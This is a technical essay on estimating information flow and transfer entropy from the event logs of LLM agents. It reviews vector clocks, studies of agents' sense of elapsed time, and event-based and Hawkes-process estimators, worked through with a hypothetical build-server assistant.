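The logical clock assigns 2 to the failure report and 3 to the merge, so the report seems to come first. With vector clocks, one event happened before another exactly when none of its counts is higher and at least one is lower. The failure report has the higher tester count and the merge has the higher committer count, so the two are concurrent. The merge's tester count of 1 shows that the committer had received only the first report.

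This better defines the past for transfer entropy, as all events that happened before the predicted event instead of all events higher up in the log. Bollig built a similar rule into ZipperGen, a framework for coordinating several agents, so that a committer decides using only the reports that have reached it.

Vector clocks grow with the number of processes, and Mattern considers them impractical or at least resource-intensive for very large systems. An analyst can often reconstruct the order of events afterwards if the log shows which request each result belongs to and when each message entered an agent's context. Unrecorded channels are a bigger danger, because if two agents read and write the same file and the log omits this, their events will look concurrent when one may have influenced the other.

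A partial order is compatible with many sequences. *Cross-organisational Process Mining from Message Logs* (2026) studies records from organisations that each have their own clock, and accepts every sequence that keeps each process's events in order and puts the sending of a message before its receipt. The number of such sequences grows quickly. Two agents that record six events each and exchange no messages allow 924. An analyst whose method needs a single sequence could calculate the transfer entropy separately for each sequence in a sample. A flow that appears in only some of them may come from the arbitrary ordering of concurrent events.

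### Dependences that span many steps

For a single agent that makes one call at a time, the happened-before relation does little to narrow down what influenced the current event, because it includes every earlier event. Most of those earlier events are irrelevant to the current one, and the relevant ones may not be recent.

Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentTrails* that neighbouring tool calls may be unrelated, while a call may reuse a result from many steps earlier. In one of their examples, an agent solves a physics problem about a hypothetical hydrogen atom. Several calls look up or calculate quantities needed for one constant, and two later calls each use that constant to calculate an energy shift. The log lists these calls one after another, which hides that some are independent.

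AgentTrails tries to recover such links from a finished log. It first looks for exact matches, such as a file name or web address that appears in one call's result and again in a later call's arguments. It keeps weaker matches, such as shared search terms, as candidates, and a language model then proposes corrections. The system rejects any correction that would make a result depend on a later call. To test the method, Wu and colleagues have marked 234 dependencies by hand in ten logs, but so far they describe the results only as promising.

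The build-server assistant's memory file could create links of this kind. Suppose the note from 09:20:10 reads "hold all releases until the database is fixed", and the assistant acts on it two days later. A history of the last five tool calls would not include the note, and a history long enough to include it would need more data than the log contains, as with narrow bins. Using the recovered links as the history would require much less data.

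If an analyst searches a log for links where a result reappears in a later call, and then measures information flow only along those links, the flow will look strong partly because of how the links were selected. Finding the links in one set of sessions and measuring the flow in another would reduce this bias.

### Rounds in Riedl's guessing experiment

Step counts raise few of these difficulties when agents act in rounds. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) provides a clear example. Ten agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They did not know one another's guesses or the size of the group. If all ten react to "too high" the same way, the total tends to swing too low, so the group does better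 when its members react differently.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- *Plain.* The agents received the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
- *Persona.* Each agent also received an invented character, with an occupation and a personality.
- *Persona and others.* The agents also received an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

Riedl examined whether the agents' behaviour was coordinated. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Riedl calculated the mutual information between one round and the next rather than transfer entropy, a related measure. The one-round lag suits groups that swing back and forth. Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and sorted the results into high and low.

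Pair synergy is the information about two agents' next guesses that their current guesses provide only in combination. Triplet information is how well three agents' current guesses predict the group's next error (its total minus the target). A further test is whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual agents' guesses do when their separate contributions to the prediction are added up.

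Short records can produce positive values by chance, so Riedl compared the measurements with data shuffled in two ways. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within each round, which preserves every round's total but removes any agent's lasting role. The other reorders the game in blocks of two rounds, using the same order for all agents, which disrupts patterns over time. Each block stays intact, so about half of the one-round transitions remain, making this a fairly strict baseline. The corrected value is the measured value minus the median of 200 block-shuffled values.

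| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Group error predicts itself better than its parts do (p-value) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Triplet information above baseline (p-value) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and about 5% of groups would pass a single test by chance. Pair synergy was therefore more common than chance would produce in every condition. But only the guesses of agents told to think about the others predicted the group's next error. Riedl concludes that this instruction turned a loose collection of agents into a coordinated group.

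The triplet result is striking, but the evidence for synergy is less secure. Only 3.5% of individual groups passed the group-error test, fewer than chance alone would produce, so the case for synergy rests on tests that pool all the groups. The pair-synergy results also depend on the analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels and removed steady trends over time, the third condition showed no significant synergy (p = 0.99). When the baseline was a group of simple programs that always guess the midpoint, the third condition was the only one with significant synergy (p = 0.025). The games were also short, with 23% of groups finishing before round ten, yet the calculation for each pair requires estimating the frequencies of 16 combinations.

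Using rounds as steps causes none of these weaknesses. Within a round, no agent sees another's guess before making its own, so the ten guesses are concurrent. The feedback depends on all ten and reaches every agent before the next round, so every guess in one round happens before every guess in the next. The round number therefore captures the whole partial order. The agents' prompts list past guesses and feedback by round, without times, so a slow server doesn't change what the agents see.

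Rounds require every agent to wait for the slowest one. When Riedl repeated the experiment with other models, agents running Alibaba's Qwen3 often went over the same reasoning without settling on a guess, so Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess after re-evaluating more than once. Agents that work at their own pace have no rounds, and grouping their events into artificial rounds would again put causes and effects in the same step.

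## Whether elapsed time can influence an agent

A step count treats the 19 quiet minutes before the second build exactly like the 80 seconds before the third. This loses something only if the assistant could have responded to the difference, and there is a good argument that it could not:

1. A language model's next output depends only on the text it receives and on random sampling.
2. That text contains no durations unless someone writes them in.
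3. Durations in the environment therefore cannot affect what the agent chooses.
4. A step count therefore loses nothing about the flow from environment to agent.

Let A be the agent's next action, P its prompt and D all the durations in the session so far. The argument is then that I(A; D | P) = 0, which means that durations don't help predict the action once the prompt is known. At 09:20:00, for example, the assistant's prompt is the earlier conversation followed by "build failed". If the harness adds no times, a build failure two days later would give the same prompt, and therefore the same chance of a "hold".

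The equation requires the whole prompt, but an analyst usually works with a short history of event types. Suppose slow deployments print a warning and the assistant holds the next release after reading it, but the analyst's data record only "deployed". The deployment's duration would then help predict the hold, even though the assistant responded only to the warning. Apparent information flow from durations to actions is therefore weak evidence that the agent is sensitive to time.

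### Models that receive no times

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) uses "temporal blindness" for the failure to account for time that passes between messages. The researchers built 1,864 conversations, on subjects ranging from stock prices to archive records, that end with a question an earlier tool result might still answer. Each conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long pause before the last question. Human annotators judged whether the assistant should call the tool again or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

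The score averages how often a model calls the tool when people would and how often it refrains when people would refrain. Guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. This fits the argument, because the three versions of a conversation are then identical. A model can infer that stock prices go out of date faster than archives, but not how long the pause was.

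Adding a timestamp to every message helped only a little, and no model scored above 65%. With timestamps, most models called tools more often, both where people would and where they would not. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suspect that models use the number of turns to judge how old a result is. If so, a step count describes these models better than clock time does. However, training small open models on part of the dataset greatly improved their scores, so an analyst can't assume that other models are equally insensitive to elapsed time.

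Models also estimate their own speed poorly. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how long they would take on 68 tasks. The median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. In another test, the models had to pick the slower of two tasks. GPT-5 was right on only 2 of the 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder was faster, which suggests that it judged by apparent difficulty. When asked afterwards, without timestamps, how long its answers had taken, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8.

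### How durations get into the text

In practice, durations reach the prompt in several ways, some of which nobody intended:

| Route | What the model can learn | What a sequence of event types keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timestamps in messages or tool output | the duration itself | nothing |
| Timeout set by the harness | whether the tool exceeded the limit | the same, if "timed out" is a type |
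| Repeated checks or retries | roughly how long the task took | the number of checks |
| Parallel tool calls | which tool finished first, if the harness lists results in that order | the order |
| Interruptions | how far the agent had got when a message arrived | the message's place in the sequence |

An assistant that repeatedly checks a deployment in effect learns its duration rounded up to the next check. Suppose it checks every 60 seconds, and each check returns only "pending" or "done". A deployment that takes 30 seconds produces one "done", and one that takes 90 seconds produces a "pending" and then a "done". If these two durations are equally likely, the text gives the full 1 bit of information about which occurred. If the durations are instead 30 and 50 seconds, the text is the same for both and gives no information about which occurred.

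Durations can therefore affect what an agent chooses, so the argument's third step is false as a general claim. But its conclusion partly holds. The extra "pending" is an event that a step count includes. If all influence passes through the text, using a step count loses no information about the agent's choice as long as the analyst keeps everything the model read, including any printed times. Reducing events to types such as "deployed" loses information because it removes those times.

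Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested how much models rely on such cues. They asked three agents how long their own finished runs on 23 tasks had taken. The agents were Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Every transcript the researchers examined contained cues such as tool durations or timestamps in program output. With these cues, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed them, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and about 2.6 for the other two.

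Short science questions caused most of Sol's and Astra's errors. Without them, the typical error factors were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable, even with no explicit time cues. The length of the transcript may explain some of this accuracy, because a step count can give a rough estimate of elapsed time. In a preliminary study with earlier models, the number of visible events had a correlation of 0.91 with running time in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex.

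Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest, in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, that models can convert a token count into an estimate of clock time. They report supporting evidence from a test in which models judged how long dialogues lasted. The ability varied with model size and reasoning.

### Agents that check the clock

An agent with a clock tool can look up the time. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, studied this with synthetic Chinese conversations in which a user books an appointment, leaves, and later returns to ask how to plan the evening. In the main condition, the prompt was byte-for-byte identical whatever the date, and only the clock tool's output changed.

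Four models that show their reasoning checked the clock in 157 of 168 conversations, while a fifth model did so in 1 of 42. Even when agents had checked the clock, 42 of their 92 scored answers after the appointment date still treated the appointment as upcoming. Across several conditions, 120 answers contained this mistake, and the reasoning for 116 of them included a statement that the date had passed.

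Su and colleagues compared 40 pairs of answers, each with one from the day before the appointment and one from thirty days after it. All 40 earlier answers treated the appointment as upcoming, as did 17 of the 40 later ones. If the two dates are equally likely, the date's influence on whether an answer treats the appointment as upcoming is about 0.37 bits, out of a possible 1.

Individual models differed widely from that average. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped the outdated plan in all 9 of its pairs, which gives 1 bit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept it in 10 of 11, which gives about 0.05 bits. The samples are small, but the gap is wide enough to show that time's influence has to be measured for each model. That influence also depends on how the dates are presented. Adding a note that stated the current date, the appointment date and whether the appointment had passed eliminated the mistake in every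 model.

An analyst could easily miss the influence of elapsed time. The log contains a call to the clock followed by a result both before and after the appointment, and only the content of the result differs.

### Elapsed time as a hidden input

Developers can also give a model the time without putting it in the text. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) fed the number of elapsed seconds directly into the internal activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, leaving the original model unchanged and training a small addition to it. The text described a situation, such as a saved result that expires after a set period, and the model chose between actions such as reusing the result and refreshing it.

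| Elapsed time supplied | Correct choices |
| --- | --- |
| True time, hidden | 93.1% |
| Hidden time set to zero | 55.1% |
| Hidden time from another example | 33.2% |
| True time in the text, with a model trained to read it | 98.9% |

The text was the same in the first three conditions, so the hidden input caused the differences. When the wrong time implied a different action and that action was among the options, the model chose it about 90% of the time. This is a counterexample to the premise that only text and random sampling affect the model's choice. A measurement that counts time in steps would miss this influence even if it included the complete text.

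The premise still reasonably describes agents that receive only a prompt. Written timestamps worked better than the hidden channel, and the hidden-time model did poorly on one kind of task that had appeared in its training only in combination with others. Siavoshian and colleagues present the hidden channel mainly as a research tool, because an experimenter can set the time to zero, swap it between examples or make it contradict the text.

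### When the agent acts

The argument applies only to which action an agent chooses. The timing of the action is a separate part of the information in a log. A prompt determines the probabilities of the next tokens, but not how quickly the server produces them.

The text can also influence timing. In their main experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added to each of 222 tasks an instruction to work for a set period. They requested three durations for each task, the longest typically 16 times the shortest.

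| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |

The number in the user's message therefore provides a lot of information about when Astra will stop, but little about when Fable will. A step count captures part of this effect, because an agent with time left may check its work again, which adds steps. But the agent can also just wait, and a sleep counts as one step whether it lasts one minute or fifty. Of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent rechecked earlier work in 74 and called a sleep command in 14 after it appeared to have finished.

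In an experiment by She and colleagues on simulated server commands, durations in the environment influenced how long some agents waited. After each attempt, the next prompt included the number of checks the agent had made and the time that had passed. Over 12 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortened their waits and so discovered sooner that the command had finished. The prompt also included advice to start with a cautious wait and then reduce it, which partly explains the trend. GPT-5.1 chose good waits from the start.

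If an agent checks once per attempt, every attempt has the same event types: sleep, check, and done. A count of these types would show no flow from environment to agent, even though the agent adjusts to measured durations. The flow appears only if the analyst also records the length of each sleep or the times of the events.

### From agent to environment

The argument also doesn't apply in the direction from agent to environment. A build server doesn't read the assistant's prompt, and it may respond differently to a "hold" after six seconds than to one after ten minutes. Suppose releases go out automatically after ten seconds, and half of all "hold" calls arrive too late. The event type "hold" then leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the release was blocked, and knowing the assistant's delay removes it.

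*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested the same model under both kinds of limit. Two agents running GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiated a job offer with several terms, such as salary and start date. Under a clock limit, they had four, five or six minutes, and each message used up time at a simulated speaking rate of 150 words per minute.

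| Limit | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
| --- | --- |
| Clock, with the total stated once | 4% |
| Clock, with the remaining time shown every turn | 32% |
| Five to nine turns | 98–100% |

This model closes almost every deal when the limit is counted in turns, but almost none when it is measured in clock time. Sehgal and colleagues caution that the conditions are not perfectly matched, since a turn limit also removes the time penalty for long messages. A lack of information about the time doesn't fully explain the difference either, because a repeated reminder to act with urgency, with no number in it, worked better than the countdown.

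Time spent thinking can also reduce what an agent gets done. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 reasoning tokens per message and sent only about 2.5 messages per negotiation. When the total time was stated once, Qwen3-8B closed 31% of deals with reasoning switched off and none with it on. A turn count cannot show why the deals failed, because it counts each message as one step however long the model thought about it.

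### The Engagement Process

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent as receiving one observation, taking one action, and repeating. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, replace this alternation with two separate streams of events on a shared timeline. Time advances in ticks, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the model has four parts:

- *Actions.* The agent starts a set of actions, A_t, which may be empty.
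- *Observations.* The environment produces a set of observations, Y_t, which may also be empty. Their probabilities depend on the current state, s_t.
- *State.* The next state depends on s_t and A_t. The state includes unfinished processes, so a deployment continues while the agent does nothing.
- *Utility.* Each tick has a reward or cost, which can include the cost of time spent thinking.

With one-second ticks, the build-server log has a "deploy" action at tick 5, a "deployed" observation at tick 45, and no events in between. If every tick contained one observation followed by one instantaneous action, the model would reduce to the usual alternation of observations and actions. The model's benefit is that it makes timing explicit. Li and colleagues don't claim that it can represent anything new, because a conventional model could also track unfinished processes in its state.

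Their deliberation test shows what can go wrong when a step has no duration. In each episode, a simple learning program faced a task with a deadline and chose one of five thinking modes. Slower modes were more likely to succeed. The researchers trained one policy in an environment where thinking took time and another where it was instantaneous, then tested both where it took time. In a second version, the program faced a chain of tasks, so time spent on one left less for the next.

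| Test | Training | Slowest mode chosen | Timed out | Succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One task | with time | 21.2% | 0% | 46.7% |
| One task | steps only | 93.6% | 79.0% | 16.1% |
| Chain of tasks | with time | 15.9% | 3.7% | 50.1% |
| Chain of tasks | steps only | 84.0% | 88.9% | 8.4% |

This result was almost inevitable, because the slowest mode is the best choice when thinking longer carries no penalty. It demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often real agents make this mistake. Training can also have the opposite effect and teach a model to limit its token use. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a token budget stated in the prompt, and rewarded only correct answers that stayed within it. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the model answered correctly within the budget 73% of the time, compared with 28% for a version rewarded only for correctness.

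Other experiments varied when information reached the agent. In a simulated patrol, a program that could respond to alarms at any tick resolved 90.9% of them, while one that had to finish its current routine first resolved 51.5%. In an office task that measured time in generated tokens, an assistant wrote a long document while urgent emails arrived. It missed 53% of email deadlines when it saw new messages only after finishing a unit of work, 44% when it checked at fixed intervals, and 31% when each email could interrupt it.

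These three arrangements also give the assistant different information about time. If it sees emails only between units of work, an email can produce the same prompt whether it arrives early or late in a unit. If emails interrupt the writing, the unfinished text shows roughly when each one arrived. Whether elapsed time can influence an agent therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

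The Engagement Process describes an interaction but doesn't measure information flow. Calculating transfer entropy from its ticks would reintroduce the problems of clock bins. Li and colleagues note that exact event times could replace the ticks. The data would then be two streams of events, with no bin width to choose.

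## Event-based estimators that use exact times

Event-based estimators measure how much the source's past improves a continuous forecast of when the target's next event will happen. They use the event log directly, whereas methods based on clock bins or step counts first turn it into a sequence of states and then measure how well the past predicts the next state.

### Event rates and the continuous-time formula

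The event rate λ(t) is the expected number of events per unit of time at moment t, given the history. In a very short interval dt, the probability of an event is λ(t) × dt. The rate can change at any moment, even between events. For the build-server assistant, the rate of replies is close to zero while no message is waiting, rises when one arrives, and drops again after the reply.

Transfer entropy compares two rates for the same target. One, λ_x, uses only the target's own history. The other, λ_x|y, also uses the source's history. Spinney and colleagues show that the transfer entropy rate is

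T(Y→X) per unit time = (1/τ) Σ log₂ [λ_x|y(t_i) / λ_x(t_i)],

where the sum runs over the times t_i of the target's events and τ is the length of the log. The formula is exact for an infinitely long log of a process whose statistics don't drift. As in the step-by-step version, an event's contribution is negative if the source's history made it less likely. A quiet night adds to τ but adds no terms to the sum.

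Spinney and colleagues work through a simple model of two neurons that also suits the build server. Suppose builds finish at random, once every 20 minutes on average, and the assistant replies to 90% of messages, always within ten seconds and never twice. In the model, the reply rate is constant from the message until the assistant replies or ten seconds pass. For 90% of messages to get a reply, that rate must be −ln(1 − 0.9)/10, or 0.23 per second. To an observer who can't see the messages, replies seem to arrive at random at 0.9 per 20 minutes, or 0.00075 per second. The ratio of the two rates is about 307, so each reply contributes log₂ 307 = 8.3 bits. At 2.7 replies per hour, the total is about 22 bits per hour. This approximation works when the time between messages is much longer than the ten-second window.

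The result depends on how precisely the message predicts the time of the reply. If all replies came within five seconds instead of ten, each would contribute one more bit. If the delay were always identical, the transfer entropy would be infinite, because an exact time carries unlimited information. Real timestamps have limited precision, so an estimate from a log is finite. But for an agent that retries after exactly ten minutes, the estimate may depend mostly on how finely the log records time.

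Spinney and colleagues show that the continuous-time formula gives the value a binned transfer entropy rate would approach as the bins shrink to zero, if an analyst could estimate the rate perfectly at each width. *A Development of Continuous-Time Transfer Entropy* (2019) treats this limit more rigorously. In practice, an event-based estimator can estimate this value without using ever narrower bins and the ever longer histories they require.

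Exact times also settle how to treat events that share a bin. In *Directed Information, Causal Estimation, and Communication in Continuous Time*, Weissman, Kim and Permuter (2011) study directed information, which is related to transfer entropy but counts the source's current interval as known. They prove that dividing time more finely never increases directed information, and they define the continuous-time version as the lowest value that any division approaches. One of their examples is a source that only copies the target after a short delay. For the build server, this could be a dashboard that displays each of the assistant's replies a second later. If the intervals are wide, the dashboard appears to predict the replies because each reply shares an interval with its copy. This false flow disappears when the intervals are shorter than a second.

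### Why quiet stretches cancel on average

The sum over events leaves out part of the information in a single session, because the absence of an event can also be more or less expected. For one particular record, Spinney and colleagues define the *pathwise transfer entropy*:

Σ ln [λ_x|y(t_i) / λ_x(t_i)] + ∫ [λ_x(t) − λ_x|y(t)] dt.

Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. The integral covers the time between events. It grows when the source's history lowers the expected rate and shrinks when that history raises it.

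For the assistant that answers 90% of messages, the contributions are:

| What happens | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| 19 minutes pass with no message and no reply | +1.2 bits |
| A message goes unanswered for ten seconds | −3.3 bits |
| A reply arrives | +8.3 bits, minus up to 3.3 bits for the wait before it |

Over many builds, the integral averages zero because both rates must give the same long-run number of replies, 0.9 per build. Knowing about the messages changes only when those replies are expected. On average, λ_x|y removes as much from the integral in the seconds after a message as λ_x adds during the quiet minutes.

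This cancellation doesn't happen within a single session. If the assistant ignores a "build failed" message, the sum has no term for it because there was no reply, and the loss of 3.3 bits appears only in the integral. The sum is therefore enough to estimate the average flow, but finding the session in which an agent stopped responding requires both parts of the formula.

Spinney and colleagues also simulated a source that briefly raises the target's event rate. When the target's events came in a cluster, the first contributed a lot and later ones contributed less, because the target's own recent activity already made another event seem likely. An event just after the source's influence ended made a negative contribution, because the target's history still predicted a high rate while the source's history correctly predicted a lower one. Similarly, when one message sets off a burst of tool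 calls, most of the information could be in the first call.

### Separating timing from type

The formula so far treats all replies as identical. Distinguishing "deploy" from "hold" requires a separate rate for each event type. *In-Context Learning of Temporal Point Processes with Foundation Inference Models* (Berghaus, Seifner and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard form for such a rate, which is the rate of any event multiplied by the probability that an event at that moment has the given type. If replies are arriving at 0.2 per second and 90% of replies at that moment would be "deploy", the rate of "deploy" is 0.18 per second.

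The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the contribution of an event of type k at time t splits into two parts:

log₂ [λ_x|y(t, k) / λ_x(t, k)] = log₂ [λ_x|y(t) / λ_x(t)] + log₂ [p_x|y(k | t) / p_x(k | t)].

The first part measures how much the source helps predict that an event happens now. The second measures how much the source helps predict the event's type once its time is known. Either part can be negative for a single event, but not on average.

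Spinney and colleagues derive their formula for processes that jump between states, using the rate of jumps into each state. This version leaves out events that don't change the state. If the state is the latest call, for example, it misses the second call when an assistant calls "deploy" twice in a row. Defining the state as the separate counts of each type of event avoids this problem, because every event then changes the state.

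Suppose the assistant's replies match their messages 90% of the time, as in the earlier calculations, and arrive according to the ten-second model. The type part is then 0.53 bits per reply and the timing part is 8.3 bits, for a total of 8.8 bits. This total mostly reflects how promptly replies follow messages, so a reader given only the total would learn almost nothing about whether the assistant obeys the messages.

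The two parts also respond differently to the environment. If builds finish half as often, the time of the next reply is harder to guess without seeing the builds, so the timing part rises by one bit per reply, while the type part stays at 0.53 bits. Since the assistant's behavior hasn't changed, an analyst comparing agents with different workloads should compare the parts separately.

### A flow that exists only in the timing

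Some flows have no type part. Suppose an assistant makes only one kind of call, a status check, and a load signal from the server sets how often it checks. The signal switches at random between "busy" and "quiet" dozens of times a minute and spends half its time in each state. The assistant checks at a rate of 1.5 calls per minute when the signal is busy and 0.5 when it is quiet.

The assistant's own history doesn't help predict its next call, because the signal has switched many times since its previous call. So λ_x stays at the average of one call per minute. Three quarters of the calls happen while the signal is busy, and each contributes log₂(1.5/1) = 0.58 bits. The other quarter happen while it is quiet, and each contributes log₂(0.5/1) = −1 bit. The average is 0.75 × 0.58 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.19 bits per call.

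If each call is a step, the transfer entropy is zero. Every step has the same value, so there is no uncertainty for the signal to remove.

A slower signal would carry less information per call by this measure. If the signal switched once every few hours, a run of closely spaced calls would already show that the server was busy, so the signal would add little information beyond the assistant's own history.

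Weissman and colleagues provide another way to interpret the 0.19 bits. They measure the penalty for forecasting a rate of x̂ when the true rate is x as

x ln(x/x̂) − x + x̂.

Forecasting one call per minute incurs a penalty of 0.108 nats per minute when the true rate is 1.5, and 0.153 when it is 0.5. The average is 0.131 nats, or 0.19 bits, per minute. They prove that whenever a source sets the rate of a stream of events, the directed information from the source into the stream equals the total penalty for forecasting that rate without the source. The penalty is never negative at any moment because it averages over whether an event occurs, whereas the contribution of a single event can be negative.

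### The nearest-neighbour estimator

In a real log, nobody knows the rates. Shorten and colleagues avoid estimating them directly by comparing the histories that precede events with the histories at arbitrary moments. By Bayes' rule,

rate after history h = average rate × (how common h is at target events) / (how common h is at arbitrary moments).

For example, if a message is 200 times as likely to have arrived five seconds before a reply as five seconds before an arbitrary moment, then a reply is 200 times as likely as usual five seconds after a message.

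The estimator describes each history by a few exact intervals. With one interval for each process, some histories from the build-server log are:

| Moment | Time since last reply | Time since last message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:20:06 (a reply) | 1,201 s | 6 s |
| 09:21:34 (a reply) | 88 s | 4 s |
| 09:10:00 (arbitrary) | 595 s | 600 s |
| 09:21:00 (arbitrary) | 54 s | 60 s |

The short gap after a message distinguishes the replies from the arbitrary moments. Two numbers per row can exactly represent delays of four seconds and twenty minutes, whereas half-second bins would need thousands of entries to cover the same span.

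The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose how many intervals to keep for the target and for the source. The first interval runs from the moment of observation back to the latest event. Each further interval runs back to the event before that.
2. Record the history at every target event.
3. Record the history at many other moments, placed evenly or at random, regardless of when the target's events happen.
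4. For each target event, find the distance from its history to the kth most similar history at other target events, and to the kth most similar history at the arbitrary moments. Distance here is the sum of the differences between corresponding intervals. Take the larger of the two distances as a radius, and count how many histories of each kind lie within it.
5. Repeat step 4 with the source's intervals removed.
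6. Use the counts to estimate how much more common each history is at target events than at arbitrary moments, with and without the source. Average the logarithm of the ratio between these two estimates, and multiply by the target's average event rate.

The actual calculation includes small corrections for the number of neighbours and for remaining differences in distance. Using a common radius for both kinds of history makes some errors cancel. The radius is smaller where similar histories are plentiful and larger where they are rare, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one resolution for the whole log.

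Neighbouring histories often contain the same intervals, so they are not independent. The estimator therefore ignores any neighbour whose history overlaps in time with the one under study.

Analysts still have to choose a few settings. *Homophilic wiring principles underpin neuronal network topology in vitro* applied the estimator to cultured neurons with four intervals of target history, two of source history and ten neighbours, using the free software package CoTETE. A history that is too short can mislead. For example, if two builds finish in quick succession and the second message waits in a queue, a single source interval measures the time since the wrong message, while a second interval would include the right one.

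Agent logs raise two problems that recordings of neurons mostly don't. First, the estimator uses event times but not event types. An analyst could use it for the timing part and estimate the type part by counting, as in the earlier calculations for replies. Second, many logs round times to the second, which can make several histories identical. The distance between them is then zero, and its logarithm is undefined. Adding a small random offset to each time would fix this, but it would make any result below one second meaningless.

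### Tests against binning

Shorten and colleagues first tested the estimator on pairs of unrelated processes, for which the true transfer entropy is zero. Each process produced events at random, averaging one per unit of time, and the records contained between 100 and 100,000 target events. The event-based estimates were close to zero on average even for short records. They varied widely when the estimator used only one neighbour, but considerably less when it used five. Binned estimates varied little, but they were much too high for short records and approached zero only as the amount of data grew. An analyst who used bins on a short log could therefore mistake this error for information flow.

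The second test used a pair with a real connection. The source produced events at random at 0.5 per unit of time. The target had the same base rate of 0.5, but after each source event its rate rose to a peak of about 5.5 half a unit later, and returned to the base rate after one full unit. The true transfer entropy, calculated from the known rates, is 0.5076 nats per unit of time, or about 0.73 bits. Shorten and colleagues used up to a million target events:

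| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Event-based, one target interval | settled slightly above the true value |
| Event-based, two or three target intervals | settled close to the true value |
| Bins of 0.2 units | settled at about half the true value |
| Bins of 0.1 units | had not settled after a million events |

The slight overestimate occurs because one interval doesn't always cover the full unit of time in which the target's own past is informative. The estimator therefore attributes to the source some information that the target's past already contained.

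The narrower bins failed because they need long histories. Covering one unit of time takes ten bins of 0.1 for each process, which allows 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, compared with 2¹⁰ for the wider bins.

This is strong evidence against binning for processes like the simulated one, with precise delays and exact timestamps. The evidence is weaker for agents, because the researchers knew how far back the source's influence reached, and the base rate and the shape of the response never changed in the simulation. A language-model agent's latencies can range from milliseconds to hours, and a software update can change its behaviour partway through the log.

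The amount of data also limits the estimator. *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons* (Shorten, Priesemann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it could recover the connections in simulated networks of 50 neurons, each with five inputs. The method added one source at a time to each target's list, choosing the source that contributed most beyond those already on it. With 3,000 events per target and little synchrony between neurons, it recovered the networks almost perfectly. With only a few hundred events, it missed many connections, but most of those it reported were real.

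The build-server assistant replies once every 20 minutes, so it would need about six weeks to produce 3,000 replies. Measuring the flow from one source is easier than measuring a network of 50 neurons, so fewer replies might be enough. A single session will still often be too short, so an analyst would have to combine sessions and assume the agent behaved similarly in all of them.

Computing time is less of an obstacle. When Shorten and colleagues inferred the connections in a simulated circuit of three neurons, the event-based method took 13 minutes on 20 processor cores, and the binned method took 37 minutes. Both times depend heavily on the settings.

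### Hawkes models

With less data, an analyst can assume a particular shape for the event rate and fit only a few numbers. The most common choice for events that trigger other events is the Hawkes model, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. In the version used by Deng, Ye and Xie (2026), in *HawkesLLM*, the rate of process i at time s is

λ_i(s) = μ_i + Σ α_ji e^(−β(s − t)),

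where the sum covers every earlier event, t is the event's time and j is the process that produced it. The background rate μ_i covers events that nothing in the log triggers. Each event of process j raises the rate of process i by α_ji, and this increase fades at speed β. The ratio α_ji/β is the average number of extra events in i that one event in j triggers directly.

If the build server had a background rate of zero, α = 0.18 per second and β = 0.2 per second, each message would trigger 0.9 replies on average, after an average delay of five seconds.

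Information flow is easy to find in a Hawkes model. *Graphical Modeling for Multivariate Hawkes Processes with Nonparametric Link Functions* (2016) describes the model as the equivalent, for events, of the autoregressive models that economists use to predict a series from its own past. One series "Granger-causes" another if the past of the first improves prediction of the second, and transfer entropy is based on the same idea. In a Hawkes model, j does not Granger-cause i when the function linking j to i is zero, as when α_ji = 0. *Learning Granger Causality for Hawkes Processes* (2016) estimates these functions from event sequences and adds a penalty that pushes weak ones to exactly zero.

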